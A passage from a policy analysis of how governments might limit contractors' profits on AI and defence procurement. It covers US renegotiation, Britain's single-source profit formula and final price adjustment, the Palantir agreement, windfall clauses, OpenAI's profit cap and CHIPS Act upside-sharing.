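Congress let companies leave "standard commercial articles" out of renegotiation. To qualify, a company had to keep the product in stock or sell it from a price list, and charge the government no more than it charged private customers for similar quantities. At least 35% of its sales of the product also had to fall outside renegotiation, a threshold Congress raised to 55% in 1968.

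A subscription to a frontier model would probably have met this test, because developers publish their prices and sell mainly to private customers, but a version built for one military unit probably would not have. The 55% requirement is stricter than requiring only that the product be on sale, since it requires private customers to buy enough of it for their decisions to hold down the price. The price they pay may still include an excess return.

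### Why renegotiation ended

Congress never made renegotiation permanent, but extended the law every few years until 1976. It failed to extend the law that year, so the Board had no authority over profits earned after 30 September 1976. The Board worked through its backlog until its funding ended on 31 March 1979.

By then the Board had few defenders. Contractors called its decisions arbitrary and slow, and said it punished the companies that controlled their costs best, even though it had been instructed to reward efficiency. Others thought it redundant, because the Truth in Negotiations Act now let officials examine costs before agreeing on a price. The Board also had a small staff to handle the thousands of reports it received each year. Its supporters in Congress tried to give it more resources and firmer standards, but could not get a bill passed.

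When renegotiation ended, the Vinson-Trammell percentage limits from the 1930s came back into force, because Congress had suspended them only for contracts that were subject to renegotiation. Congress removed the limits in 1981. Since then, American law has relied mainly on cost disclosure.

### How Britain sets a price without competition

Britain's rules come from the Defence Reform Act 2014 and the Single Source Contract Regulations made under it. They cover "qualifying defence contracts", which are mostly contracts worth at least £5 million that the Ministry of Defence awards without competition. The defence minister Luke Pollard said that the regulations cover around half of defence spending on equipment (Hansard, 2026). In July 2026, the Single Source Regulations Office, an independent public body that advises on the rules and settles disputes about them, put the value of the contracts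 covered since 2015 at £140.1 billion (SSRO, 2026).

For most of these contracts, the law prescribes the price:

price = allowable costs × (1 + contract profit rate)

A cost is allowable if it is appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable in the circumstances. Both sides must be satisfied that it meets this test, and the ministry can at any time require the company to prove it. The parties can use estimated costs, as in a firm-price contract, or actual costs, as in a cost-plus contract.

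The SSRO's *Guidance on the baseline profit rate and its adjustment 2026/27* (2026) explains the four steps that produce the profit rate.

| Step | Purpose | Range for 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline profit rate | Starting point, based on comparable companies | 9.10% of cost |
| Cost risk adjustment | Reflects the financial risk that the company takes on | Up to 2.275 percentage points either way |
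| Incentive adjustment | Rewards results better than the contract's basic standard | 0 to 10 percentage points |
| Capital servicing adjustment | Reflects the cost of financing the company's capital | Depends on the company |

To find the baseline, the office takes a group of companies that do similar work and calculates their median profit as a share of cost. It then averages the figures for the last three years, according to the SSRO's *Key Questions and Answers* (2026). The baseline rate rose from 8.56% in 2025/26 to 9.10% in 2026/27. A company keeps the rate that was in force when it signed, unless the parties amend the contract.

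This method compares a company with similar ones, so it does not establish whether the company's return is excessive. If most of the similar companies are overcharging, the median will be too high. The companies in the comparison group also mainly do development, manufacturing, maintenance and support. For some activities, including IT services, the office suggests that the parties consider a different rate if there is clear evidence that the usual one would be unfair.

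The risk adjustment can move the baseline by up to a quarter. On a cost-plus contract, where the ministry bears most of the risk, the parties start from the full reduction, which gives a rate of 6.825%. The final step compensates a company for financing its buildings, equipment and day-to-day work. It can also reduce the profit rate of a company that has more short-term debt than short-term assets, on the reasoning that the company can earn interest on its creditors' cash. This partly addresses the problem with judging American contractors by their margins alone, since companies that tie up less of their own money should receive a lower rate.

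Until June 2026, the incentive adjustment could add only 2 percentage points. With the new limit of 10, a company could in principle reach a rate of about 21.4% before the capital adjustment. The ministry decides whether to offer the incentive, and the company has to achieve a result that an independent person could verify, so effort alone does not count. For example, delivering a radar early would qualify if the contract defined "early".

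In May 2026 the government also announced plans to lower the starting profit on low-risk work and raise the contract threshold to £25 million. The higher threshold would exempt nearly all small and medium-sized firms from the rules, which would still cover 97% of the value of single-source contracts, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence firms incentivised to deliver on time*. Another proposal, an "innovation uplift", would give extra profit to companies that develop products with their own money and no guaranteed contract. Frontier developers finance much of their work this way, so an uplift could matter a great deal to them. A fair uplift would have to reflect how likely the product was to fail.

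### What the company has to report

The rules depend on regular reporting by companies. Within a month of the contract's initial reporting date, a company must submit a statement explaining how the parties calculated the profit rate. On firm-price and similar contracts, its later updates include a forecast of any final price adjustment, the payment that shares an unexpected profit or loss. Within 12 months of finishing the contract, it must report its actual costs. It must also keep records that the ministry can use to check the price, and some suppliers have to report their overheads.

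If the two sides disagree about costs or profit, either can ask the Single Source Regulations Office for help. On some questions, the office can make a binding decision and change the contract price. American officials who wanted to see TransDigm's costs had no comparable body to turn to.

### Sharing an unexpected profit

Suppose the parties agree on allowable costs of £100 million and a profit rate of 8%, so the firm price is £108 million. The company then completes the work at a cost of £85 million. Its profit is £23 million, which is 27% of its actual cost and nearly three times the £8 million that both sides expected.

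Under *The Single Source Contract Regulations 2014*, the company keeps all profit up to 5 percentage points above the agreed rate, and the ministry takes a rising share of anything beyond that. The thresholds in this case are 13%, 18% and 23% of the actual cost of £85 million.

| Profit as a share of actual cost | Profit in this band | Ministry's share | Amount returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13% | £11.05 million | None | £0 |
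| 13% to 18% | £4.25 million | 25% | £1.0625 million |
| 18% to 23% | £4.25 million | 50% | £2.125 million |
| Above 23% | £3.45 million | 75% | £2.5875 million |
| Total | £23 million | | £5.775 million |

The company returns £5.775 million and keeps £17.225 million, or 20.3% of its actual cost. The ministry ends up paying £102.225 million. It receives a little under 40% of the £15 million that the company saved.

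At the top of the scale, the company keeps less of each further saving than the table suggests, because the thresholds are percentages of actual cost and fall when the cost falls. If the company saved another £1 million, it would keep only £115,000, not the £250,000 implied by the ministry's 75% share of the top band. The company therefore has less incentive to look for the saving.

The ministry also shares losses. If the work had cost £120 million, the company would have lost £12 million. The ministry would have paid 25% of the first £5.4 million (5% of the contract price) and half of the remaining £6.6 million, a total of £4.65 million, leaving the company with a loss of £7.35 million. But the company bears the first £8 million of any overrun alone, because until costs pass £108 million, the overrun only reduces its profit.

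The Vinson-Trammell limits would have been much harsher on the same £23 million profit. The table below ignores tax and the company's other contracts.

| Rule | Company returns | Company keeps | Profit kept, as a share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cost-data law, if the disclosures were accurate | £0 | £23 million | 27.1% |
| UK final price adjustment | £5.775 million | £17.225 million | 20.3% |
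| Vinson-Trammell aircraft limit, 12% of price | £10.04 million | £12.96 million | 15.2% |
| Vinson-Trammell ship limit, 10% of price | £12.2 million | £10.8 million | 12.7% |

Renegotiation has no row because the result would have depended on the board. The board might have let a company keep the whole £23 million if it had found a cleverer way to do the work, or taken most of it if the company had exaggerated its estimates.

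Britain's adjustment happens only if one side gives notice. It covers only firm, fixed and volume-driven prices, which all rest on estimates agreed in advance, and only amounts of at least £250,000. The ministry has at most three months to give notice after it receives the company's final cost report. If it misses the deadline for the contract as a whole, it can lose the money. The ministry can also choose not to apply the adjustment to a main contract worth less than £50 million, according to the SSRO's *Guidance on the Final Price Adjustment* (2026). Incentive payments are excluded from the calculation, so a company that earns one keeps it in full.

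### The agreement with Palantir

On 30 December 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £240.6 million agreement with Palantir, an American software company, running from April 2026 to March 2029. Palantir's platform combines and analyses an organisation's data and includes AI tools. It resembles a frontier model commercially, though it isn't one, because Palantir sells the same underlying software to governments and private companies.

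The agreement almost certainly falls under the single-source rules. The ministry bought the software for defence purposes, held no competition and agreed to spend far more than £5 million. The regulations exclude contracts with foreign governments, some international defence programmes and contracts for land, none of which describes this agreement. Ministers can also exempt a contract, but there is no sign that they exempted this one.

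The ministry's own paperwork also suggests that the Palantir contract comes under the single-source pricing rules, though not consistently. In its notice of the signed contract, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), the Ministry of Defence justifies the direct award on the ground that this is a new "qualifying defence contract". The government's *Guidance* on defence procurement confirms that officials can use this ground only for contracts that come under those rules. But the notice refers readers to an earlier one, *UK5* (2025), in which officials relied on different grounds, namely that only Palantir could supply the software and that changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. Pollard gave Parliament the same two grounds, as reported in UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect whether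 the pricing rules apply, because a contract can qualify whichever ground the ministry uses to avoid a competition.

Under the standard formula, the parties would have started from the 2025/26 baseline profit rate of 8.56%. The risk adjustment could have moved it to anywhere from 6.42% to 10.70%, and the incentive adjustment, then limited to 2 percentage points, could have raised it to as much as 12.70% before the capital adjustment. The ministry has not published which pricing method it used, and another method limits profit much less.

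### Software sold at a market price

Since April 2024, the parties to a qualifying defence contract have been able to use "commercial pricing" when a market price can serve as a reference. The ministry then judges the price against the market instead of building it up from costs. Under the SSRO's *Alternative pricing guidance* (2025), which applied when Palantir signed, the relevant questions include whether the product has substantially the same specifications as one already supplied, and whether the earlier sale was made in an open market or a competitive environment.

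Commercial pricing removes both limits on profit described above. There is no percentage to add to allowable costs, and the final price adjustment cannot apply. The company still has reporting duties under the regulations, and officials still have to be satisfied with the price, but if the company makes ten times its costs at a genuine market price, it can keep the money.

The choice of method could have changed the price substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that Palantir's allowable costs for this agreement were half the price, or £120.3 million. At the 2025/26 baseline rate, the formula would have produced a price of £130.6 million, £110 million less than the ministry agreed to pay. If the costs were £221.6 million, the formula would have produced the agreed price of £240.6 million, and the choice would have made no difference. Nobody outside the negotiation can tell which figure is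 closer to the actual costs. Those costs would also depend on how much of the software's development cost the parties assigned to this customer.

It is hard to say whether the market is a good test of Palantir's price. The ministry said publicly that moving to another supplier would mean rebuilding its data systems, getting them approved again for secure use and retraining its staff. Companies choosing a platform for the first time face none of those costs and can use rival offers to negotiate with Palantir. The ministry benefits from their bargaining power if it pays the price they negotiated, but not if it pays a list price that few of them pay, though both could be called market prices.

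The previous agreement also lasted three years and was worth £75 million, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). In a February 2026 debate in Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley said that Britain was "entirely locked into" a contract with a company that was raising its price. Pollard replied that there was a clear military need for the service and that the ministry wanted more companies to offer AI. He did not say how much of the increase came from wider use and how much from higher prices, so the totals do not show whether Palantir exploited its position. Another MP, Calum Miller, pointed out that Palantir had charged the government £1 for a trial during the Covid pandemic. OpenAI's $1 offer to American agencies raises the same concern that the price could rise once an agency depends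 on the product.

The ministry said that anyone could request a redacted copy of the contract 90 days after the award. A copy that names the pricing method would show whether the profit rules limit what Palantir can earn, even if the figures are blacked out.

The British rules could apply to a frontier model in much the same way, but only if it is bought for defence. They would not normally cover a tax office or hospital that bought the same model without competition. For a military purchase, the developer would have a good case for commercial pricing if it supplied its standard model, and a weaker one if it trained a special version on classified data that no other customer could use.

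The ministry could also divide a contract into parts and price them differently. If it bought a bundle like the one OpenAI supplies to the Pentagon, it could pay a market price for access to the model and use the profit formula for the engineers' time. This would limit the developer's profit on its staff but not on the model.

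## Windfall clauses that take effect only at very large profits

Britain's final price adjustment gives the ministry a share of the profit once a company earns 5 percentage points more than the agreed rate. Supporters of windfall clauses would set the threshold far higher, so that companies share only profits larger than almost any company has ever earned.

Ordinary profits compensate investors for risk, and people often disagree afterward about how large that risk was. If profits reached a noticeable share of the world's output, there would be a different concern: a few shareholders could own most of the gains from a technology that had put many other people out of work. American competition law might not prevent this, because it does not forbid a monopoly that a company wins fairly. Supporters of windfall clauses want companies to promise to share such profits now, while they are so unlikely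 that the promise costs very little.

### The 2020 proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a windfall clause in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with a threshold of perhaps a trillion dollars a year. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the suggestion into a detailed design. They worked at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, and OpenAI was among their funders.

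Under their design, a company that builds or uses advanced AI voluntarily signs a binding contract with a "distributor", a body that would receive the money and spend it for the public good. The company's annual payment depends on its profit before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a relative threshold because AI might make the world economy grow very quickly, which could make a trillion-dollar profit much less remarkable than it is today.

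The payment works like an income tax with brackets. The table applies illustrative rates to a company whose profit equals 2% of gross world product.

| Profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit in this bracket | Company's profit in this bracket | Amount it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
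| Total | | 2% | 0.209% |

A company whose profit equals 2% of gross world product owes 10.45% of that profit, or 0.209% of gross world product. If the world produced $100 trillion that year, the company would earn $2 trillion, give away $209 billion and keep $1.791 trillion before tax.

These terms are lenient for such a rich company. If its profits equaled 1% of gross world product, it would give away only 0.9% of them. At 10% of gross world product it would give away about 18%, and at 20% about a third.

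O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should benefit. They suggest the money go to people around the world, because AI could destroy jobs in countries that have no AI companies to tax. One of their sketches, a "Windfall Trust", comes close to a universal basic income. Another possibility is to spend the money on whatever does the most good per dollar, such as preventing malaria. They want the distributor to answer to the public, but also suggest giving signatories some influence over the spending to make signing more attractive.

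### How far away the threshold is

O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm whose profits exceeded 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company, had reached about 0.06% in 2018.

World output was about $111 trillion in 2024, so the 1% rate would have started at a profit of $111 billion and the 20% rate at $1.11 trillion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported a pre-tax profit of about $120 billion that year and would have owed less than $100 million under the clause. It would have owed this mostly because of its advertising business, since the brackets count all of a company's profit, not just profit from AI.

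Companies that sell little besides AI are almost certainly much further from the threshold. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025, which would have been very low for a company about to earn $111 billion a year.

A windfall clause would therefore do nothing about most of the overcharging that worries supporters of profit caps. TransDigm could have sold every part at 40 times its cost without owing anything. The clause also doesn't distinguish excess returns from other profits. A company that spent $100 billion on a project with a one in eight chance of success would need a payoff of $1 trillion to give its investors an expected return of 25%. A profit that large could therefore be fair compensation in a single year, though it would be much harder to justify if it recurred every year.

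But a whole company's profit is easier to measure than the profit on one contract, because nobody has to decide how much of a model's training cost to assign to the government contract. The company's published accounts already include all its customers and costs.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what a windfall clause would cost a company with an optimistic 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year, based on an OECD forecast of world output. They discount the payments by 10% a year, multiply the total by the 1% chance and get an expected cost today of $649 million. They compare this with the $447 million that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year.

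The estimate understates the cost of the promise because of how it discounts future payments. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1. Over four decades the difference is large, and the usual method gives about $1.08 billion. However, Gilead gave its money in one year, while the company's figure covers every payment it would ever make.

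In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers who want AI to benefit everyone. It might also be less likely to face punitive taxes or nationalisation if it became enormously rich. These benefits would start when it signed, decades before any large payment.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe how Union Minière, a Belgian mining company, waited too long to offer a share of its profits. The company earned huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. By 1946 it feared nationalisation and offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

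Directors of an American company must act in its interests, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could lawfully sign a windfall clause, because courts judge such decisions by what was reasonable at the time. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, which would have been absurd pay if anyone had foreseen it.

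For the same reason, the most important companies are the hardest to sign up. Promising to share a windfall costs almost nothing for a company that thinks it will never earn one, and the expected cost rises with the company's chance of earning one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies can be expected to become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, so they describe the project as urgent.

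### Could a windfall clause make AI development safer?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes another reason for companies to sign. It adds a windfall clause to an earlier model of a race to build transformative AI, meaning AI that irreversibly changes most important aspects of society. In the model, companies take fewer risks when the winner has promised to share the prize.

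Each company starts with a capability, which determines how quickly it can develop the technology. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

If there is no disaster, the winner's payoff is 1 and each loser's is 1 − *e*. The number *e*, or "enmity", describes how much a company minds losing to a rival. At 0 it is as happy as if it had won, and at 1 it regards losing as no better than a disaster. If the companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second company by Δ, the winner's safety level is

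*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

A company with a big lead can be careful without falling behind, but if its lead is small and losing would be terrible, it cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

Now suppose every company promises to give away a share *τ* of the prize if it wins. Let *d* be how much companies dislike the money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as *e*. The winner's safety level becomes

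*s* = Δ(1 − *τd*) / [*e*(1 − *τ*)], again up to a maximum of 1

A windfall clause makes winning less valuable compared with losing, so companies have less reason to cut corners. For example, let the leader's advantage be 0.2, *e* be 0.5 and *d* be 0.2.

| Share of the prize promised | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
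| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The winner does better by giving away nearly two-thirds of the prize, because otherwise there is a 60% chance that nobody gets anything. But at the rates O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, a company earning 2% of gross world product would give away about 10% of its profit, which is too little to improve safety much in this example.

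In the model, the clause takes effect only if every company signs, so a company loses nothing by signing while a rival holds out. It will sign if it prefers everyone joining to nobody joining. Bova and colleagues find that companies often have this preference, especially in more dangerous races. With two companies, moderate enmity and no knowledge of who is ahead, their formulas give a 23% chance of disaster without a clause. In that case, both companies would promise the entire prize as long as *d* was at most about 0.4.

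Most companies would still want to sign the clause after learning who was ahead. A company would refuse only if its lead were so large that it would be perfectly safe even without the clause, because it would then be giving away money and getting nothing in return. A single refusal is enough to stop the clause from taking effect.

The model also assumes that only one company wins, and Bova and colleagues leave multiple winners to future research. This matters because the Pentagon can already buy frontier models from several competing developers. If AI profits eventually reached 3% of gross world product, one company earning all of them would pay 0.409% of gross world product under the 2020 brackets, but four companies earning equal shares would pay a combined 0.026%, about a sixteenth as much. That may be reasonable if the purpose is to prevent one company from becoming too powerful, but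 it is a poor result if the purpose is to pay for universal benefits.

### Investment, rivals and evasion

The simplest objection is that companies will invest less if they have to share the gains. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause affects only very unlikely profits, which investors hardly consider when they decide whether to fund a company. This is a good reply for a start-up, but a much weaker one for a company already in the upper brackets that is deciding whether to build its next data centre. If the data centre returned 20% before tax, a 25% tax and a 50% windfall payment, both charged on the full profit, would leave 5%, and the company would probably not build it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause might discourage some innovation, but argue that sharing the gains would matter more once profits were that large.

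Investors might also prefer rivals that have not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could pay in shares and give new investors a better claim on windfall profits than the recipients of the donation. But a company could exploit this by continually issuing new shares. If it had 100 shares when it signed and later issued 300 that were free of the clause, only a quarter of its profit would be subject to the clause, and the 20% rate would effectively fall to 5%. The rule that everyone must sign leaves investors no unsigned rivals to prefer, but it lets any one company block the clause.

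A company might instead move its profits to another company that had not signed the clause. The 2020 design counts the profits of the whole corporate group, so moving money to a subsidiary would not help. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that selling the AI business to an outsider would be pointless, because if the business was worth $3 trillion, the company should not accept less, and the sale price would count as profit under the clause.

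They assume that everyone can see what the business is worth. Suppose the directors privately expect a new model to be worth trillions, while outsiders value it at $50 billion. The company could transfer the model to a company that hasn't signed the clause for $50 billion of that company's shares, then give those shares to its own shareholders. The shareholders would own most of the future windfall, and the transfer would have cost them nothing under the clause. To prevent this, a contract would have to restrict transfers of important technology long before anyone knew which technology was important.

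### Weak remedies in English courts

If a company broke its promise in this way, an English court might not be able to do much about it. The paper *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies the lack of good remedies as the clause's most serious problem under English law.

English courts usually award damages for a broken contract, aiming to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its word. When the loss depends on something that might have happened, the judge estimates the chance and awards nothing if it is merely speculative. Suppose the company's directors think there is an 80% chance that the model will eventually produce $200 billion for the distributor, making the expected loss $160 billion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $2 billion, and a more sceptical judge would award nothing, so breaking the promise would be much cheaper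 than keeping it.

The distributor could ask the court to order the company to carry out the contract. But courts may refuse if they think money is an adequate remedy, or if an innocent buyer already owns the technology. They also refuse to order a company to keep a promise if the other side gave nothing in return.

The problem is less severe once a company has earned the windfall, because the distributor would be claiming a sum set by a formula in the contract and the judge would not need to predict anything. However, the company might move the technology years before it earns the windfall.

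To make the clause harder to avoid, *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start, listing prohibited ways of avoiding it, and requiring the company to act in good faith. English courts have traditionally been hostile to broad duties of good faith, so specific prohibitions would probably be more reliable. For example, the contract could require the company to give notice before transferring any AI technology to another company in return for shares, which would give the distributor time to ask a court to stop the transfer.

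Getting the whole industry to sign could also create a problem under competition law. If developers publicly encouraged one another to join, each would be revealing how it planned to behave, and the British competition regulator might treat this as unlawful coordination. The agreements would then be void. This is unlikely, according to the analysis, but companies would find it harder to avoid coordinating if every one of them had to sign.

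### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind and dropped it six years later. It started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to raise billions of dollars for computing power (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million.

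OpenAI's cap applied to each investor and employee individually, not to the company's total profit. OpenAI negotiated a separate limit with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower multiples. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so the limit of 100 times the investment did not apply to it. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple had fallen to "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which also notes reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year. At that rate, a limit of 6 times an investment would reach about 37 times after ten years.

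A multiple of 100 was not necessarily generous. Investors who thought the chance of success was about one in eleven would need success to pay 100 times their money for an expected return of 25% a year over ten years. OpenAI had no commercial products in 2019, so that estimate of its chances was reasonable. Unlike O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, the cap partly reflected the risk at the time of the investment.

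OpenAI never had to pay out under its cap on investors' returns. By 2025, it wanted to raise far more money, and half of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank depended on restructuring the company. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, all OpenAI shareholders now own ordinary shares with no limit on their returns.

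In exchange, the nonprofit received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, as OpenAI's chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). It also received the right to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain, who had opposed the original plan, point out in their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps or how many extra shares the nonprofit could receive.

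The exchange probably made the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and worse off if it earns a windfall, which is the situation OpenAI's original promise was meant for. Suppose the old caps allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI produced $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, but a 26% stake would give it $312 billion. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but the stake would give it $1.3 trillion. The extra shares would narrow this gap by an unknown amount.

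The nonprofit had a legal right to the excess profits, but it was also supposed to control the company, which made it responsible for a business that needed new investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were the main outside check. The Delaware Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the state had no objection after more than a year of review. The two states obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain, including powers for the nonprofit over safety decisions, but they did not preserve the caps. A windfall clause needs a party that is independent of the company and would lose something by giving the clause up.

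### The clause as a condition of a government contract

A government that buys AI could be that independent party. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their clause as a voluntary promise, but they mention a precedent for including one in a public contract. When American local governments subsidise a private sports arena, the contract sometimes entitles the public to a payment if the owner later sells the team at a windfall profit. Their proposal does not cover AI procurement, so this section extends the idea to it.

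A contract with a government would remove some of the legal weaknesses. The government would be paying for a service, so the company could not argue that its promise was a gift. The government could also demand notice of transfers, inspect the company's accounts and stop buying from it if it broke the agreement.

Whether the clause is enforced may depend on who would receive the money. If the company had to pay a global fund, the government would lose nothing if the company failed to pay, so it might recover little in damages. The contract would have to give the fund its own right to sue, which English law allows. If the company had to pay the national treasury, the government would have a strong reason to enforce the clause, but people in other countries would get nothing.

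Several governments might also claim the same profits. If ten of them each demanded 20% of a company's profit above the threshold, the company would owe 200% of that profit. The governments could avoid this by agreeing on one payment and dividing it, perhaps based on how much each had spent with the company. A government that provided 1% of the company's revenue would then receive $2.09 billion of the $209 billion in the earlier example.

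A government can be a weak enforcer too. It might waive the clause in return for a lower price or military access to a new model, especially if changing supplier had become very difficult. OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to the excess profits when the company needed money, and a defence ministry that depended on its supplier could do the same. Requiring the legislature to approve any waiver would make this harder.

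Most government contracts are also too small to buy such a promise. If a developer received the full $200 million possible under one of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements and made a 10% profit, it would earn $20 million. By O'Keefe and colleagues' estimate, a company with a 1% chance of a windfall would give up $649 million by agreeing to the clause. The money alone would justify signing only if the company put its chances of a windfall below about 1 in 3,200. Frontier developers raise money by persuading investors that their prospects are much better than that. They are also willing to turn down contracts whose terms they dislike, as Anthropic did with its follow-up deal.

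A government could offer more by attaching the clause to a large framework agreement covering all its departments, or to something developers need more than a single order, such as land and electricity for data centres. It could also offer not to limit ordinary profits. In Britain, a developer might accept a windfall clause in exchange for a market price instead of one set by the defence profit formula. The Pentagon has less to offer here, because many developers are already exempt from submitting certified cost data and have no profit limit.

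A government could also tax windfall profits, which would apply to companies whether or not they sold to the state. O'Keefe and colleagues support well-designed taxes but prefer the clause, mainly because it could spread the money internationally and would not need a political majority. An earlier version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggested that a company might not have to pay under the clause if that payment and its taxes together became too high. A government contract would need a similar rule, since the government would collect both the payment and the taxes.

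Finally, the contract may end decades before the windfall arrives. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was due to end in July 2026 and has been extended only to June 2027, while O'Keefe and colleagues use 2060 in their example. If the clause expired with the contract, a developer could avoid it by declining to renew once large profits looked likely. But a company asked to give up a share of any future windfall, with no time limit, in return for a single order would either refuse or charge more. A compromise would be to keep the clause in force for 15 or 20 years after the last payment, and to bind any company that acquired the technology during that period. Each new order would extend the clause, so it would last longest for the suppliers the government kept using.

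## Public shares in the gains from publicly funded technology

A developer has little reason to promise a government part of its future profits in return for one small order. Governments have obtained such promises when they had more to offer, usually because they were paying for part of a factory, a weapon or a computer program. Mazzucato's argument is strongest for measurable contributions like these. American chip subsidies, British defence research and privately financed British hospitals have all come with a public share in the gains, though the sums recovered have mostly been modest.

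### Upside-sharing in chip subsidies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered companies grants and loans to make semiconductors in the United States. The first funding notice, NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, covered chip factories, wafer plants and large plants that make chipmaking materials and equipment. A company that received more than $150 million in direct funding might have to accept upside-sharing, which gives the public funder part of the gains if a project earns more than forecast. The proceeds would go back into the subsidy programme, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly.

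The applicant first forecast the project's cash flows. It then agreed with the Commerce Department on a threshold above that forecast and the government's share of any cash flows beyond the threshold. Total repayment could not exceed 75% of the grant.

Suppose a company receives a $1 billion grant for a factory and forecasts $5 billion of free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs and investment. The parties set the threshold at $6 billion and the government's share at 25%. If the factory generates $9 billion, the company owes 25% of the $3 billion above the threshold, or $750 million. Its payment is capped at that amount, so it would owe no more if the factory generated $20 billion. The 2020 Windfall Clause, by contrast, sets rates that rise as profits grow.

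Using the applicant's own forecast to set the threshold discourages companies from understating their expected profits. A low forecast makes a project seem to need a larger grant, but it also lowers the threshold, so the company will owe money sooner if the project does well. The ceiling weakens this effect, because a company never has to repay more than 75 cents for each extra dollar of grant it obtains by understating its profits.

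The agreement also covers a project rather than the whole company, which gives some chipmakers a way around it. Intel uses much of its factories' output in its own products. It could set a low internal price for those chips, so the profit would appear in its product business instead of the factory's accounts. Officials would have to agree on a method for pricing such sales and check that the company used it.

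### From a profit share to shares in Intel

Intel's CHIPS Act agreement, signed in November 2024, required it to give the government a percentage of each project's cumulative free cash flow above set thresholds. Intel disclosed in a filing on 29 August 2025 that this requirement no longer applied, according to Awesome Capital's *Intel's CHIPS Act Requirements Waived After U.S. Government Takes Stake* (2025).

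A week earlier, the Trump administration had exchanged Intel's remaining grants for shares. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reports that the government would receive 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government had already promised Intel all of this money, which Notebookcheck breaks down as $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. According to Fortune (2025), the administration saw the grants as a needless giveaway and hoped to make a profit on them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says U.S. govt will take a 10 percent ownership stake* (2025) gives the government's price as $20.47 a share, on a day when Intel's shares closed at $24.80, so the government had an immediate paper profit of about $1.9 billion.

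For taxpayers, the shares were probably a better financial deal than upside-sharing. Intel's CHIPS grants came to about $7.9 billion, so under a 75% ceiling it could have owed at most about $5.9 billion. The government's shares are worth more than that whenever Intel trades above about $13.70, and their value has no ceiling. They also gain value if Intel succeeds for reasons unrelated to the subsidised factories. However, the government receives cash only from dividends or share sales.

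Much of the government's gain came from Intel's existing shareholders, who had expected the company to get the same money without giving the government a tenth of its stock. A company considering a future grant might reasonably worry that the next administration will change the terms again.

The government also gave up much of its control over how Intel used the money. Intel no longer has to reach certain project milestones if it shows it has already spent $7.9 billion on eligible costs. It still cannot use the grants for dividends or share buybacks, or sell control of the company to certain prohibited groups, according to Channel News' *CHIPS Act Requirements for Intel Waived*. The government has no board seat and will generally vote with Intel's directors. It can buy up to another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below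 51%.

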